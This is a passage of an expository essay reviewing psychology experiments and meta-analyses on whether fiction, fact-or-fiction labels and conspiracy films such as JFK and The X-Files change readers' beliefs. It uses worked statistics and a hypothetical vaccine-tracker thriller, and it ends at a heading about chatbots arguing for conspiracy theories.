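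According to general theories of persuasion, a change in belief lasts when people have thought hard about the arguments and soon fades when it is based on superficial impressions. Readers of a kidnapping story rarely think hard about seat belts, so these theories predict that the story's effect on their beliefs will fade rather than grow. If careful thinking had caused the effect, we would expect it to depend on readers' need for cognition, but Appel and Richter found no such link for the false claims. This is evidence against careful thinking as the cause, but it doesn't show that absorption in the story is the cause.

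Their experiment offers no evidence that more absorbed readers changed their beliefs more, so that evidence has to come from other studies. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti describe a check in which Green and Brock measured the beliefs of fifty people five to nine weeks before those people read the story about the shopping mall. The earlier beliefs did not significantly predict how absorbed people became, which makes it less likely that absorbed readers had agreed with the story all along, although a sample of fifty could easily be too small to detect a modest link. In *Empowering Stories*, the researchers manipulated absorption directly and found that it helped explain how a story about a strong protagonist raised readers' belief in their control over their own lives. They describe the change as at least temporary, and it concerned how readers saw themselves rather than a claim about something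 like vaccines.

### Later evidence on growth over time

The closest thing to a replication is a television experiment reported in Pacific Standard's *Misinformation in TV Drama Can Gain Credibility*. Jakob Jensen and colleagues showed 147 students an episode of the legal drama *Boston Legal* in which an EpiPen, a device that injects medicine against severe allergic reactions, fails to save a child. This is very unlikely in reality. Half the students gave their views on EpiPens immediately, and the rest gave theirs two weeks later by emailed survey. The later group was more likely to endorse the false belief.

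This supports the idea that the effect grows over time, with a different medium and more participants. But the result concerns a single belief, and the two groups answered in different circumstances. Students questioned right after the programme may have guessed what the questions were about and answered cautiously, while those emailed two weeks later had less reason to. The episode also shows the device failing, whereas Brad's friends only talk about seat belts. The experiment is therefore better evidence about events in a story than about claims that characters argue for.

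*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that compared a story with a non-narrative message, such as a brochure, and measured the effects immediately and again up to 180 days later. Stories were slightly more persuasive both immediately (*d* = 0.14) and later (*d* = 0.16), with no statistically significant difference between the two effects. For beliefs, as opposed to attitudes or intentions, stories had no reliable advantage at either time. Transportation, or absorption in the story, helped explain a small part of the immediate advantage but did not explain the later one.

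Oschatz and Marker measured the gap between the effects of narrative and non-narrative messages, so their result is not necessarily a failed replication. A constant gap could mean that both effects lasted, both grew, or both faded together. They favour the last explanation because people see so many other messages every day. They also excluded studies whose control group read something unrelated, as Appel and Richter's did. Of the 14 studies they included, 12 dealt with health and seven used explicitly fictional stories. In those seven, the stories' later advantage over non-narrative messages was only *d* = 0.08, and the confidence interval just included zero.

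Other work gives no reason to expect that stories generally become more persuasive over time. In *The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change*, different groups rated their beliefs immediately, after 48 hours or after a week. Statistics persuaded people more than stories did, and vivid statistics still had an effect after a week. The effects of corrections also fade. In two experiments with 6,983 people, reported in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effects had largely gone within two weeks. If Ana read a fact-check of the thriller straight after finishing it, the correction's effect might fade before her memory of Dr Hale. This is speculation, because the fact-checks in those experiments did not address novels.

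The evidence that effects grow over two weeks therefore comes mainly from two experiments, one with a short story and one with a television episode. According to Pacific Standard, Jensen noted that both effects were larger than the average sleeper effect in a 2004 meta-analysis, and suggested that fiction may be especially prone to such effects. An equally good explanation is that small studies occasionally produce unusually large estimates, and people tend to hear about those. *Our House of Cards*, a political science conference paper, notes that nearly all research on fiction and belief change has looked only at short-term effects, so there are few other results to compare with these two.

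### From seat belts to secret plots

Appel and Richter compared 29 readers who answered immediately with 29 who answered later. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation or larger. When a study this small finds a significant effect, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. The participants were mostly women and came mainly from psychology and education classes, so the study is weak evidence about readers who seek out conspiracy thrillers.

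The choice of claims matters at least as much. Most of the 16 were beliefs that people rarely hear disputed, such as that penicillin has done more good than harm. People may have few objections ready when a character attacks such a belief, because they have never had to defend it. Many readers have already heard the tracking device claim and heard it rebutted, so they would have objections ready and the effect on them could well be smaller.

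Three topics were new to this version of the story: toxic substances in tears, the rights of students in university councils, and whether kidnappings had recently increased. Many readers would have known little about these, which makes them closer to trivia. The published results average over all the claims, so readers may have changed their minds about tears while their view of toothbrushes hardly moved. Anyone applying the result to conspiracy theories would need to know which claims changed readers' minds.

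None of the claims accused anyone of wrongdoing, either. A reader can wrongly believe that chocolate causes weight loss without suspecting anyone of lying. To accept Dr Hale's claim, Ana would also have to believe that the manufacturer and the health ministry are lying, and that thousands of people have kept quiet about it.

Dr Hale's claim would fit the views of a reader who already suspects that the vaccine hides a tracker. The closest comparison in the experiment is the true claims, which also matched what people already thought. Those claims didn't change how much people agreed, but they made people more certain for a while. A story might do the same for this reader, leaving their agreement about the same but making them more certain for a few days. Nobody in these experiments started out with such a belief, so this is only a guess.

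## The same story labelled as fact, fiction or fake

Those experiments presented *The Kidnapping* as a story, so they can't show whether readers would have believed Brad's friends more in a news report. To isolate the effect of the fictional frame, researchers have to give everybody the same text and change only how they label it.

### A murder presented as news or as fiction

Green and Brock labelled the same story as fact for some of their 97 students and as fiction for the others. The nine-page text describes a real killing, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl, Katie, in a shopping mall. It comes from *How We Die*, a non-fiction bestseller by Sherwin Nuland. The first group read it in newspaper columns, under a bold notice that an Ohio daily had reported the events. The second group read it in the layout of a literary magazine, under a notice that it was a short story and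 that any resemblance to real people was coincidental.

The story doesn't state any general conclusions, so Green and Brock asked readers about beliefs it implies, including whether psychiatric patients should be free to leave their institutions unsupervised, how often people are stabbed to death, and whether people generally get what they deserve. The label made no reliable difference to the answers or to transportation. The transportation questionnaire can detect differences between texts, though. The average score was 74 for the murder story and about 62 for a rewritten version in which a clown blowing bubbles gives Katie the giggles.

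In two more experiments, with 69 and 274 students, the label appeared on every page. One group of students reread the story and circled anything that seemed false. The less absorbed readers made about ten circles on average and the more absorbed about four, but the label had no measurable effect on the number. In the larger experiment, some students were told that the story was a physician's dream, reported at a conference on dreams, and it persuaded them about as much as it persuaded students who were told it was a news report.

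### Readers who got the label wrong

In each of these three experiments, about a third of the students couldn't correctly say afterwards whether they had read fact or fiction. This could explain why the experiments found no effect from the label, since it is unlikely to protect readers who didn't register it.

The results look different among students who got the label right. In the experiment with 69 students, those who thought they had read news were more in favour of restricting psychiatric patients, by about 11 points on a 120-point scale, or more than half a standard deviation. The larger experiment showed a similar gap of about 10 points, which just missed statistical significance. However, readers of the "dream" were closer to the news readers than to the fiction readers. In the first experiment, the only reliable difference went the other way: fiction readers thought violence was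 more common.

These comparisons may be biased by which students were left out. The later experiments asked students whether the events had really happened and excluded those whose answers contradicted the label. Green and Brock suspect that some students answered with their own opinion, and the most common mistake was to call the fiction true. The experiments might therefore have excluded students who found the "fiction" convincing or the "news" implausible. That would leave the least convinced readers of the fiction and the most convinced readers of the news, so the two groups would differ even if the label had no effect.

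The fourth experiment fixed this problem by having students circle whether the text was fiction or non-fiction before they read it, then showing them the right answer. They read a different story, about a starving boy and his dog who are stranded on an iceberg and refuse to harm each other. Only 11 of the 165 readers got the label wrong afterwards. Readers' belief in values such as loyalty averaged 4.75 out of 7, compared with 4.50 among people who hadn't read the story. Whether they thought the story was history or fiction made no measurable difference.

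This is the cleanest of the four tests, but the story's effect was only a quarter of a point, which left little for the label to reduce. If the fiction label had halved the story's effect, the two groups would have differed by about 0.17 points, and an experiment of this size would miss a difference that small more than half the time.

### An invented story and a lie

A reporter who invents a murder is lying, but a novelist who invents one isn't, because the novelist never claims that it happened. Many novelists research their settings carefully, so it is reasonable to trust a thriller to some extent on how a police station works. Readers who know that a writer set out to deceive them have less reason to trust anything in the story, including its background details.

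Appel and Maleckar (2012), in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, asked 135 students what they expected from news stories, fictional stories and fake stories, with fakes defined as untrue and meant to deceive. ("Paratext" means the material around a text, such as the genre on a book's cover.) On average, the students rated news above 4 out of 5 for trustworthiness and usefulness, fiction about 3 and fakes about 2. They also expected fiction to absorb them most. So if a fiction label does little to stop a story from changing beliefs, the reason isn't that readers expect fiction to be as reliable as news.

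For the main experiment, 186 members of a British online panel read either a shorter version of the mall story or an unrelated story from the same book. The mall story came with one of three introductions. It was a news magazine article, a short story from a literary magazine, or a story that its author had passed off as true and later admitted was a lie. Everybody then rated five statements about how dangerous psychiatric patients are, on a scale from 1 to 7:

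| Introduction | Readers | Belief that patients are dangerous | Difference from unrelated story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated story | 70 | 3.90 | – |
| News | 36 | 4.79 | +0.89 |
| Fiction | 40 | 4.94 | +1.04 |
| Lie | 40 | 4.46 | +0.56 |

People who had just read that the author made up the story still ended up more than half a point above the control group. The story had a little over half as much effect when labelled as fake as when labelled as fiction. This fits the trivia experiments, in which warning students about errors did little to stop them from repeating the errors.

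The difference between the story labelled fiction and the one labelled fake could be due to chance. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in forty, but Appel and Maleckar made three comparisons between labels, and the simplest correction for that raises the figure to about one in thirteen. They suggest that the word "fake" keeps readers from getting absorbed in the story. Readers of the story labelled fake reported less absorption, and adjusting for this reduced the gap in beliefs from 0.48 to 0.30 points. But readers answered the absorption questions after reading, so disbelief may have come first and made them less absorbed.

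The story was more persuasive when labelled as news than when labelled as fake, but only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. This makes sense if a label affects only readers who think about what it implies.

These readers also knew about the lie before they started reading. Green and Donahue (2011), in *Persistence of belief change in the face of deception*, looked at readers who took a story for fact and later learned it was false. They point out that such readers may want to correct their beliefs but be unable to.

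### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

In the British experiment, the story was significantly more persuasive as fiction than as a lie, but neither version differed significantly from the news version. These results would contradict one another if "not significantly different" meant "equally persuasive", because the fiction and the lie would then both be equal to the news, and so to each other.

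A non-significant result only means that the data are compatible with no difference. They may be compatible with quite large differences too, and a confidence interval shows how large. For the fiction and the news, the averages were 4.94 and 4.79, so fiction came out 0.15 points ahead. The standard deviations were 0.97 among 40 readers and 0.96 among 36, which gives the difference a standard error of:

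√(0.97²/40 + 0.96²/36) ≈ 0.22

For groups of this size, a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.99 standard errors either side of the estimate:

0.15 ± 1.99 × 0.22 = −0.29 to +0.59

The news version raised belief by 0.89 points, so this interval runs from the fiction label removing about a third of the story's effect to increasing it by about two thirds. The experiment is therefore good evidence that calling this story fiction doesn't remove most of its influence. It is only weak evidence that the label does nothing, because the interval includes a loss of about a third, which would matter if millions of people read the story.

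To show that two labels have practically the same effect, researchers have to decide in advance how big a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule it out. To show that the fiction label removes less than a fifth of this story's effect, or about 0.18 points, they would need well over 200 readers in each group, even if the two averages came out identical.

Appel and Maleckar cite two other papers in which news was no more persuasive than fiction. An online experiment published in 2021 used stories about four controversial political issues, presented as either news or short fiction. The format had no detectable effect on how much readers argued back or how far their attitudes changed, immediately or two days later. No experiment since 2020 seems to have found that a fiction label alone makes a story less persuasive. If the label usually removed most of a story's effect, at least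 one of these experiments should have detected it, but they could easily all have missed a modest reduction.

*Amazing but true* found some evidence that the label does matter. Across three studies, readers preferred stories presented as non-fiction, and the results suggested that they rely more on factual stories when updating their beliefs about the world. This fits common sense, since people would have little reason to ask whether a story is true if the answer made no difference to them.

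The two sets of results may be compatible if a "fact" label gives people more reason to believe a text but also more reason to check it, so that the two effects partly cancel out. In two experiments, 392 students read a persuasive speech that the experimenters described as either a real event or a dramatic creation. The fact label led some students to examine the arguments more closely, but it didn't make the speech more persuasive overall. If Dr Hale's lecture has bad arguments, calling it fiction might even make it more persuasive, because fewer readers would look for the flaws.

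### What the pooled studies add

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled studies that measured the effect of being exposed to a story. There were 74 in all, according to The Decision Lab's *Can stories change us?*, a consultancy's summary of the paper. The results are correlations, written *r*, where 0 would mean that reading the story had no linear relationship with what people believed. With groups of equal size, a correlation converts to the *d* used earlier like this:

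*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

| Outcome | Studies | Participants | *r* | Approximate *d* | Fiction and non-fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 37 | 7,376 | 0.17 | 0.35 | Significant effect for non-fiction only |
| Attitudes | 40 | 7,132 | 0.19 | 0.39 | Significant effect for fiction only |
| Intentions | 28 | 5,211 | 0.17 | 0.35 | No significant difference |
| Behaviour | 5 | 978 | 0.23 | 0.47 | Not tested |

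The last column follows The Decision Lab, which recommends non-fiction for changing beliefs and fiction for changing attitudes. That advice runs into a related statistical problem, because a significant effect for non-fiction and a non-significant one for fiction don't show that the two effects differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that non-fiction changes beliefs by 0.30 standard deviations (standard error 0.10) and fiction by 0.20 (standard error 0.12). Only the non-fiction effect is significant, but the difference between the two is 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.16, so it could easily be chance. To show that fiction changes beliefs less, a study has to test the difference itself.

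It would also be strange for fiction to change people's attitudes but not their beliefs, and for non-fiction to do the reverse. Braddock and Dillard describe the results on fictionality as mixed. They also compare different stories from different experiments. If the non-fictional stories dealt with less familiar subjects, for example, they would have changed beliefs more for that reason, not because they were true.

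*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), a newer meta-analysis, covers 77 experimental comparisons with 24,380 people. It includes only film, television and audio, and most of the comparisons set a drama against an unrelated programme or nothing. Beliefs moved towards the drama's message by 0.32 standard deviations and attitudes by 0.28, and the effects were about as large after a delay. Effects were smaller in the field than in laboratories and online, which is a reason to be careful with all the label experiments. The main analysis didn't vary whether viewers thought the events were real.

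Dubourg and Baumard (2023), in *Do Fictions Impact People's Beliefs?*, reviewed the literature and concluded that fiction has no direct causal effect on beliefs. If they are right, the label hardly matters, because there is no effect for it to reduce. But their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the British experiment, in which people randomly assigned to the "fiction" group scored a full point higher than the control group. As with the trivia tests, this could be only because the story was fresh in readers' minds. That explanation is less convincing for the effects that Rahmani and colleagues found weeks later, although many of the dramas in their sample were made to educate people, and some viewers may have taken the message as advice.

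### From a murder in a mall to a plot

In the label experiments, whether the story is true has little bearing on the beliefs in question. Katie's murder really happened, but one murder is very weak evidence about psychiatric patients in general, and readers already knew that such things occasionally happen. If the story influences readers anyway, this may be because it gives them a vivid example that comes easily to mind, and an invented example would be just as vivid. The story of the boy and his dog is even weaker evidence about whether loyalty is worth dying for.

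The truth of Dr Hale's story matters far more than the truth of the mall story. If a scientist really had found a transmitter in a vaccine, that would be close to proof, but a scene made up by a novelist is no evidence at all. Ana therefore has a much better reason to take the label into account than the readers of the mall story had, and it may well protect her better. This is only an inference, because no label experiment has tested a claim like this.

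It also applies only to beliefs that depend on the invented events. The thriller might show health officials sneering at the people they have harmed, and leave Ana with a vague sense that such officials are callous. That sense is more like the impression that malls are dangerous, and the label might do just as little to prevent it.

The mall story makes readers warier of psychiatric patients, but it doesn't portray them as plotting together or hiding anything. Conspiracy stories often contain accusations against a real company or ministry, and readers' existing trust in it may determine how they react, whatever the label. The political stories in the 2021 experiment are closer to this case, but disagreeing about a policy is different from believing that somebody is covering up a crime.

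Many readers have also heard the tracker claim debunked. The "lie" introduction doesn't cover this case, because it told readers only that the murder never happened, not that psychiatric patients are less dangerous than the story suggests. A fact-check of the tracker claim deals with the claim itself, so it would be wrong to assume that a debunked conspiracy theory keeps half its persuasive power in a story.

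The experiments also needed texts that could pass as either news or fiction. A thriller with a car chase and a villain's confession couldn't pass as news, and most readers would recognise it as fiction without a label. Carl asked the chatbot for a pamphlet and got a chapter with characters, scenes and a plot, which is a different text and not just the pamphlet relabelled as fiction. The label experiments can't show whether that chapter is more or less persuasive than the pamphlet would have been.

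## Conspiracy films and television: JFK and The X-Files

Few researchers have tested real conspiracy fiction, mostly using films or television, and their results conflict. People who had just seen Oliver Stone's film *JFK* or the satire *Wag the Dog* were more likely to believe in the kind of plot it showed, but an episode of *The X-Files* had no such effect in either of two experiments.

### Cinema audiences before and after *JFK*

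*JFK* (1991) follows Jim Garrison, a real district attorney in New Orleans who tried to prove that a conspiracy had killed President Kennedy. In 1995 the psychologists Lisa Butler, Cheryl Koopman and Philip Zimbardo published a study in which they questioned some cinemagoers before the film and others after it.

Robins and Post (1997), writing about paranoia in political films, quote the main results: people who had seen the film were significantly more likely to believe in the conspiracies it depicts, and were also angrier and less hopeful. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Liberals and the Movies*, the film doubled viewers' anger, and they were less inclined to vote or make political contributions. The psychologists put this down to a feeling of helplessness. If they are right, a conspiracy film can affect viewers' political behavior even if they never act on the conspiracy itself.

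Both groups had chosen to see a film about a plot to kill a president, so the comparison is fairer than one between viewers and the general public. But the results apply only to people who would buy a ticket, who may already have been half convinced. Viewers also weren't randomly assigned to answer before or after the film. Angry viewers may have been more willing than bored ones to fill in a questionnaire on the way out, and that alone would make the second group look angrier and more convinced.

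Robins and Post think that political films mostly strengthen beliefs people already hold. The *JFK* study can't show whether they are right, because each person answered only once. Viewers who already suspected a plot might have become more certain of it, or people with no opinion might have formed one.

### *Wag the Dog* and *The Da Vinci Code*

In *The Implications of Fictional Media for Political Beliefs*, Mulligan and Habel (2013) report an experiment in which the treatment group watched *Wag the Dog*, a film about a president who fakes a war to distract the public from a personal scandal. According to the summary in *Our House of Cards*, viewers were more likely than non-viewers to believe that presidents had staged fake wars and would do so again.

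This is better evidence that the film caused the difference, because the researchers decided who would watch it. It is also more relevant to fictional framing, because the president in *Wag the Dog* is invented, and Mulligan and Habel call the film outlandish and the belief far-fetched. The main doubt is whether the answers show a change in belief. A question about fake wars is easy to connect with a film about one, so some viewers may have guessed the study's purpose or just had a vivid example in mind.

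*The functional nature of conspiracy beliefs* (Newheiser, Farias and Tausch, 2011) examined who believes the conspiracy theory in *The Da Vinci Code*, a novel whose plot depends on a secret that the Catholic Church has supposedly hidden for centuries. It did not test whether the novel persuades people of the theory. Belief was more common among people with New Age spiritual beliefs and less common among Christians, and it may also have been linked to anxiety about death. Because these are correlations, people with New Age beliefs might have accepted the novel's claims more readily, or have held similar views before they read it.

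Newheiser and colleagues also showed participants evidence against the theory, which reduced belief specifically among the more religious, who already had a competing account of the same events. Newheiser told Live Science, in *Belief in 'Da Vinci Code' Conspiracy May Ease Fear of Death*, that such theories are hard to dislodge because they tend to be fundamental to how people see the world. That may explain why some people keep the belief, but not where they got it.

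### Two experiments with *The X-Files*

Nera and colleagues wanted an episode that conveyed a whole conspiratorial outlook rather than a single plot, so they chose *My Struggle*, the first episode of the tenth season of *The X-Files*. In it, Fox Mulder and Dana Scully discover that a worldwide elite is using alien technology to take over the United States. The episode also features murdered witnesses, mass surveillance and controlled media.

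In the first study, 81 Belgians watched all 44 minutes online, believing that the researchers were interested in how much people enjoy mainstream series. Three got the control questions wrong, and the researchers left them out. The control group rated its agreement with three statements before watching, and the other group did so afterwards. The team expected the episode to raise agreement, but the averages went the other way:

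| Statement, rated from 1 to 7 | Before watching (41 people) | After watching (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Security laws are tools of the elite to enslave the population | 4.27 | 3.62 |
| Some groups have extremely advanced military technology that they keep secret | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Western governments will break the law, and even assassinate people, to protect secrets | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Average of the three | 4.83 | 4.35 |

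(The third row is calculated from the other three.) The 0.48-point difference between the averages could be due to chance (*p* = 0.086), and the two groups hardly differed in conspiracy mentality.

Nera and colleagues wondered whether viewers had resented an attempt to influence them or silently argued with the characters. Dropout may also explain the result. The control group answered questions about elites and assassinations before starting a 44-minute episode, and the results cover only people who finished. If those who found the questions silly quit at that point, the remaining controls would score higher on conspiracy belief than the full group would have. This explanation is speculative, but it would produce the same pattern even if the episode changed no one's mind.

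The second study tested whether the drop was real, and this time the team predicted in advance that viewers would believe less. They recruited 216 people in Britain and excluded 50 who failed the checks, leaving 166. To save time, the researchers had participants read a recap of the episode and watch only its last eight minutes. They also replaced the statement about security laws with one about secret organisations that stand above governments and cause wars and financial crises for profit. Agreement before and after watching did not differ reliably for any of the three statements, so the study did not support the idea that the episode persuaded viewers or caused a backlash.

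How big an effect could the second study have missed? The standard deviation of the average ratings was 1.36. The researchers adjusted for conspiracy mentality, which correlated with the ratings at 0.69, and this removes some of the spread. If the groups were about equal in size, with 83 people each, the standard error of the difference was roughly:

1.36 × √(1 − 0.69²) × √(2/83) ≈ 0.15

The difference was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval extending about 0.3 points either side. The mall story labelled as fiction raised belief by about one point on a scale of the same length. An effect near that size would have shown up here, but a rise of a quarter of a point might not have.

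The team measured conspiracy mentality after people had watched the clip, which weakens the adjustment. If the clip made viewers more suspicious in general, adjusting for that suspicion would hide part of the clip's effect on the three beliefs. This seems unlikely, since the full episode didn't noticeably change conspiracy mentality in the first study.

### What the Bayes factors mean

A non-significant result cannot by itself show that the episode had no effect, so Nera and colleagues combined their two studies and calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under two hypotheses. The data were about four and a half times as likely if the episode had no effect as if it had an effect in either direction (Bayes factor 0.22), and 20 times as likely if it had no effect as if it raised belief (Bayes factor 0.05).

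How confident somebody should now be that the episode persuades people depends on what they thought beforehand. Suppose Ana was 80% sure that conspiracy television persuades its viewers, which is odds of 4 to 1. After seeing these results, her odds should be 4 to 20, or a probability of about 17%. Only somebody who started at 50% should end up at one chance in 21, or about 5%.

The figure of 20 also depends on what size of effect counts as "raises belief." The researchers' hypothesis covers a range of sizes, and the data are strongest as evidence against the larger ones. They are much weaker evidence against a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be very hard to detect in 244 people but could matter for a series with millions of viewers.

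### Were the groups alike to begin with?

Adornetti (2023), in *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion*, objects that Nera and colleagues never measured what their groups believed beforehand. The control group in the first study may have been more inclined to believe conspiracy theories from the start, which would have hidden a persuasive effect. But the statistical tests account for such chance differences, and a similar one would have had to occur in the larger study to hide an effect there too.

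Adornetti recommends questioning all participants before and after the story, and giving the control group a story without a conspiracy. Comparing each person's answers would pick up smaller changes, but it brings back the problem of participants keeping their second answers consistent with their first.

Miani, Adornetti and colleagues (2026) used the older design in *Leave the world(view) behind, but keep the words*. They showed Italian students *Leave the World Behind*, an apocalyptic thriller that never fully explains its disaster, and randomly assigned them to fill in a conspiracy mentality questionnaire before or after the film. In the first study, 161 students answered before and 124 after, and the averages were almost identical. Given this result and the size of the groups, an effect larger than about a quarter of a standard deviation is unlikely. A follow-up with 100 students and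 a different questionnaire found no significant difference either.

The team made this comparison only to check that the order of the tasks didn't matter, and they picked the film because it isn't openly conspiratorial, so the comparison is modest evidence about conspiracy fiction. It fits the *X-Files* result that a single viewing hardly changes how suspicious people are in general.

### Viewers who already suspect plots

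Miani and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether conspiracy-minded viewers would see a conspiracy in an ambiguous film. Students wrote essays on what the film meant, and an AI model rated how conspiratorial each essay was. Students more inclined to suspect conspiracies did not write noticeably more conspiratorial essays (the correlations were 0.06 and 0.11, neither significant).

In both *X-Files* studies, people with a stronger conspiracy mentality enjoyed the episode more. The correlations were weak, at 0.24 and 0.27, and accounted for about 6 or 7% of the variation in enjoyment. In the second study, these viewers seemed to enjoy the episode more because they found the story more plausible and coherent. They also reported fewer objections to it while watching.

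Nera and colleagues suggest that conspiracy fiction may give believers material that supports what they already think, even if it converts nobody. This is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it. The researchers didn't ask how certain people were or follow anyone who watched such series for months. An unchanged average could also hide a small rise in belief among believers and a small fall among sceptics.

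Researchers also disagree about whether enjoyment leads to belief. The Debrief's *Exciting Conspiracy Theories Offer Psychological Payoff New Research Finds* describes work by Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues, who concluded that people believe conspiracy theories partly because they find them exciting. But *Evil perceptions but not entertainment value appraisals relate to conspiracy beliefs* reports three experiments in which belief was related to how evil the supposed plotters seemed, not to how entertaining the text was.

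Two of those experiments described an election in an invented country. Readers suspected a conspiracy more when the text was more antagonistic. But they were judging what had happened in the invented country, as every reader of a thriller has to. Ana can decide that Dr Hale's fictional health minister is guilty without thinking any worse of the real one.

### Sample size, publication and length

The small sample in the first *X-Files* study does not easily explain the disagreement, because the difference it found was in the opposite direction from persuasion. Based on the standard errors of the two averages, 0.17 and 0.22, the 95% confidence interval for the episode's effect runs from a fall of about one point to a rise of 0.07, so the study on its own leaves little room for a persuasive effect.

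The studies that found effects may be less typical than those that did not. Adkins and Castle (2013), in *Moving Pictures?*, knew of only one modern film study that failed to find at least some of the effects it tested for. Even if films do change minds, small studies should miss the effect fairly often. The lack of other known failures suggests that some went unpublished, in which case the published effects are probably too large on average. Nera and colleagues preregistered their second study and published it even though the results contradicted both their original and revised predictions.

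Length is another difference. *JFK* runs for more than three hours, while people in the second study watched eight minutes of television and read a recap, which isn't how people normally watch anything. That may explain the second study's result, but people in the first watched a whole episode. Green and Brock's readers also changed their views after nine pages about a murder in a mall, so a story doesn't have to be long to have an effect. Nobody has tested the effect of watching a series every week for years, as many people did with *The X-Files*.

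### A sceptic on the screen

In The X-Files, Mulder believes in the conspiracy and Scully is sceptical. A doubtful viewer therefore has a sympathetic character who shares their doubt, and might still have that doubt after watching. Stories that present only one side lack such a character.

Some of the results fit this idea. Of the 65 people in the first study who identified with either lead, those who chose Mulder had a stronger conspiracy mentality on average (4.53 on the seven-point scale) than those who chose Scully (3.86). Identification can also matter for persuasion. In the earlier experiment with *Camino*, the film critical of Opus Dei, viewers who identified more with the main character were more influenced. Similarly, *Our House of Cards* reports that, for the *Boston Legal* episode about the EpiPen, false beliefs were linked to identification with a character but not to absorption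 in the story.

But the link between identification and belief in the *X-Files* study was no stronger among people who answered after the episode than among those who answered before it. It should have been stronger if viewers were adopting the opinions of whichever character they identified with. The sample was too small to rule this out, and the test combined identification with Mulder and identification with Scully, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. A fairer test would compare the episode with a version in which both leads believe. Even in the original, Mulder and Scully uncover the conspiracy together, so the story doesn't prove her doubts right.

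### Aliens and other implausible plots

Nera and colleagues suspect that viewers dismissed the episode because so much of it was obviously made up. *JFK* has nothing supernatural in it. The experiments with planted facts offer their explanation some support, since readers used less misinformation from stories with unrealistic settings.

The ratings from the second study complicate this. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the plausibility of the US government concealing and using alien technology at 4.33, slightly above the midpoint. They were more doubtful that this part of the story was based on facts, with an average of 3.3. So they found the idea somewhat plausible but didn't treat the episode as evidence for it, which is roughly what a fiction label is supposed to achieve.

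Implausibility can't be the whole explanation, because *Wag the Dog* is outlandish too. But its plot requires only dishonest politicians and a gullible press, which viewers may find easier to transfer to the real world than aliens.

Nera and colleagues also suggest that people resist conspiracy theories because society looks down on such theories. But average agreement with the three statements was 4.91 in their second study, well on the "agree" side, which is evidence against this explanation. Many participants already accepted that governments keep secret weapons and kill to protect secrets, so an episode of television gave them little reason to agree more strongly.

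### Beliefs that are too broad to move

The statements also had only a loose connection to the plot. *My Struggle* is about alien technology, but Nera and colleagues asked about advanced military technology in general. Mulligan and Habel's question was closer to their film, since they asked about presidents faking wars and *Wag the Dog* is about a president who fakes one. A viewer of *My Struggle* could have become more open to the idea of hidden alien craft without changing any of the three ratings. The researchers did ask about hidden alien technology in the second study, but everybody answered that question after watching, so there was no baseline.

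Adkins and Castle's experiment shows how much the choice of question can matter. They told 268 American students that the study was about film ratings. Two weeks before the screening, they asked the students about health policy among many other questions, which gave them the earlier measurement that Adornetti wanted, with less risk that students would see the connection. Each student then watched a randomly assigned film. One was *The Rainmaker*, in which an insurance company refuses to pay for the bone marrow transplant that a young man with leukaemia needs to survive. The control film was about a rock band.

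Among people who saw *The Rainmaker*, a film about a crooked insurer, support for a new agency to oversee insurance companies rose by 0.43 points on a five-point scale and was still 0.27 points higher two weeks later. The control group's answers on this question hardly changed. Support for the broader idea of "government-run healthcare" rose by only 0.11 points right after *The Rainmaker*, about the same as the 0.10-point rise after the control film.

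Government-run healthcare was also the most heavily debated of the four policies they asked about, so people may already have made up their minds about it. Nera and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an episode of *Law and Order* increased support for the death penalty but a film sympathetic to gay marriage had no effect on support for it. The researchers in that case thought gay marriage was too prominent in the news at the time. Both explanations predict that a thriller is unlikely to change someone's general view of vaccines. Their predictions differ for the claim about the tracker, which is a specific part of the plot but also something people have heard argued over for years.

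The explanation based on broad questions accounts for the most results with the fewest assumptions. It fits the *X-Files* studies, the unchanged suspicion scores after *Leave the World Behind*, and the effects of *Wag the Dog* and *The Rainmaker*. But no experiment has tested it by showing people a conspiracy film and then comparing their narrow and broad conspiracy beliefs.

### Real footage and real names

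Unlike the other films, *JFK* is not straightforwardly fiction. Robins and Post call it a docudrama, in which actors play real people and the director tries to persuade the audience that events happened as shown. Stone mixes newsreel footage of the assassination with staged scenes, some only a second or two long. The critic Ronald Steel, whom they quote, complained that viewers could hardly tell the real events from the invented ones. Stone also accuses eight groups, including the CIA, the Mafia and the Dallas police. Robins and Post, who reject the conspiracy theory, argue that so much material leaves even unconvinced viewers feeling that there must be something to it.

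Viewers of *JFK* know that Kevin Costner is an actor, but this does little to help them decide whether a particular document or witness is real. They can recognize the performances as fiction and still think the accusations may be true. Stone reinforced that impression by presenting the film as the product of careful investigation. The *JFK* study is therefore poor evidence about what people learn from a story they believe is invented.

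The film's central claim also had some official support, unlike Mulder's claims in *The X-Files*. In 1979 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Kennedy was probably killed as the result of a conspiracy. Calfano (2020), in *Government-Corroborated Conspiracies*, told randomly chosen participants about this report, and they became angrier, looked for more information and were more likely to agree with its conclusion. A viewer who checked the film's claim against the public record could come away more convinced.

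*JFK* ends with an on-screen message that the committee's files will stay locked away until 2029. According to JFK Facts' *Echoes of Dallas*, public outcry over this led Congress to unanimously pass a law on the assassination records in 1992. People were responding to a statement about real files, and they could want those files opened without accepting Stone's theory.

Fiction can persuade without real material, as *Wag the Dog* did. But adding real material probably makes the fictional frame less useful. Dr Hale's thriller is closer to *The X-Files* as long as its only evidence is a microscope in a made-up laboratory. If the author adds a genuine patent for an injectable sensor and a photograph of the real factory, Ana will have to find out what the patent is for.

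## Chatbots instructed to argue for conspiracy theories

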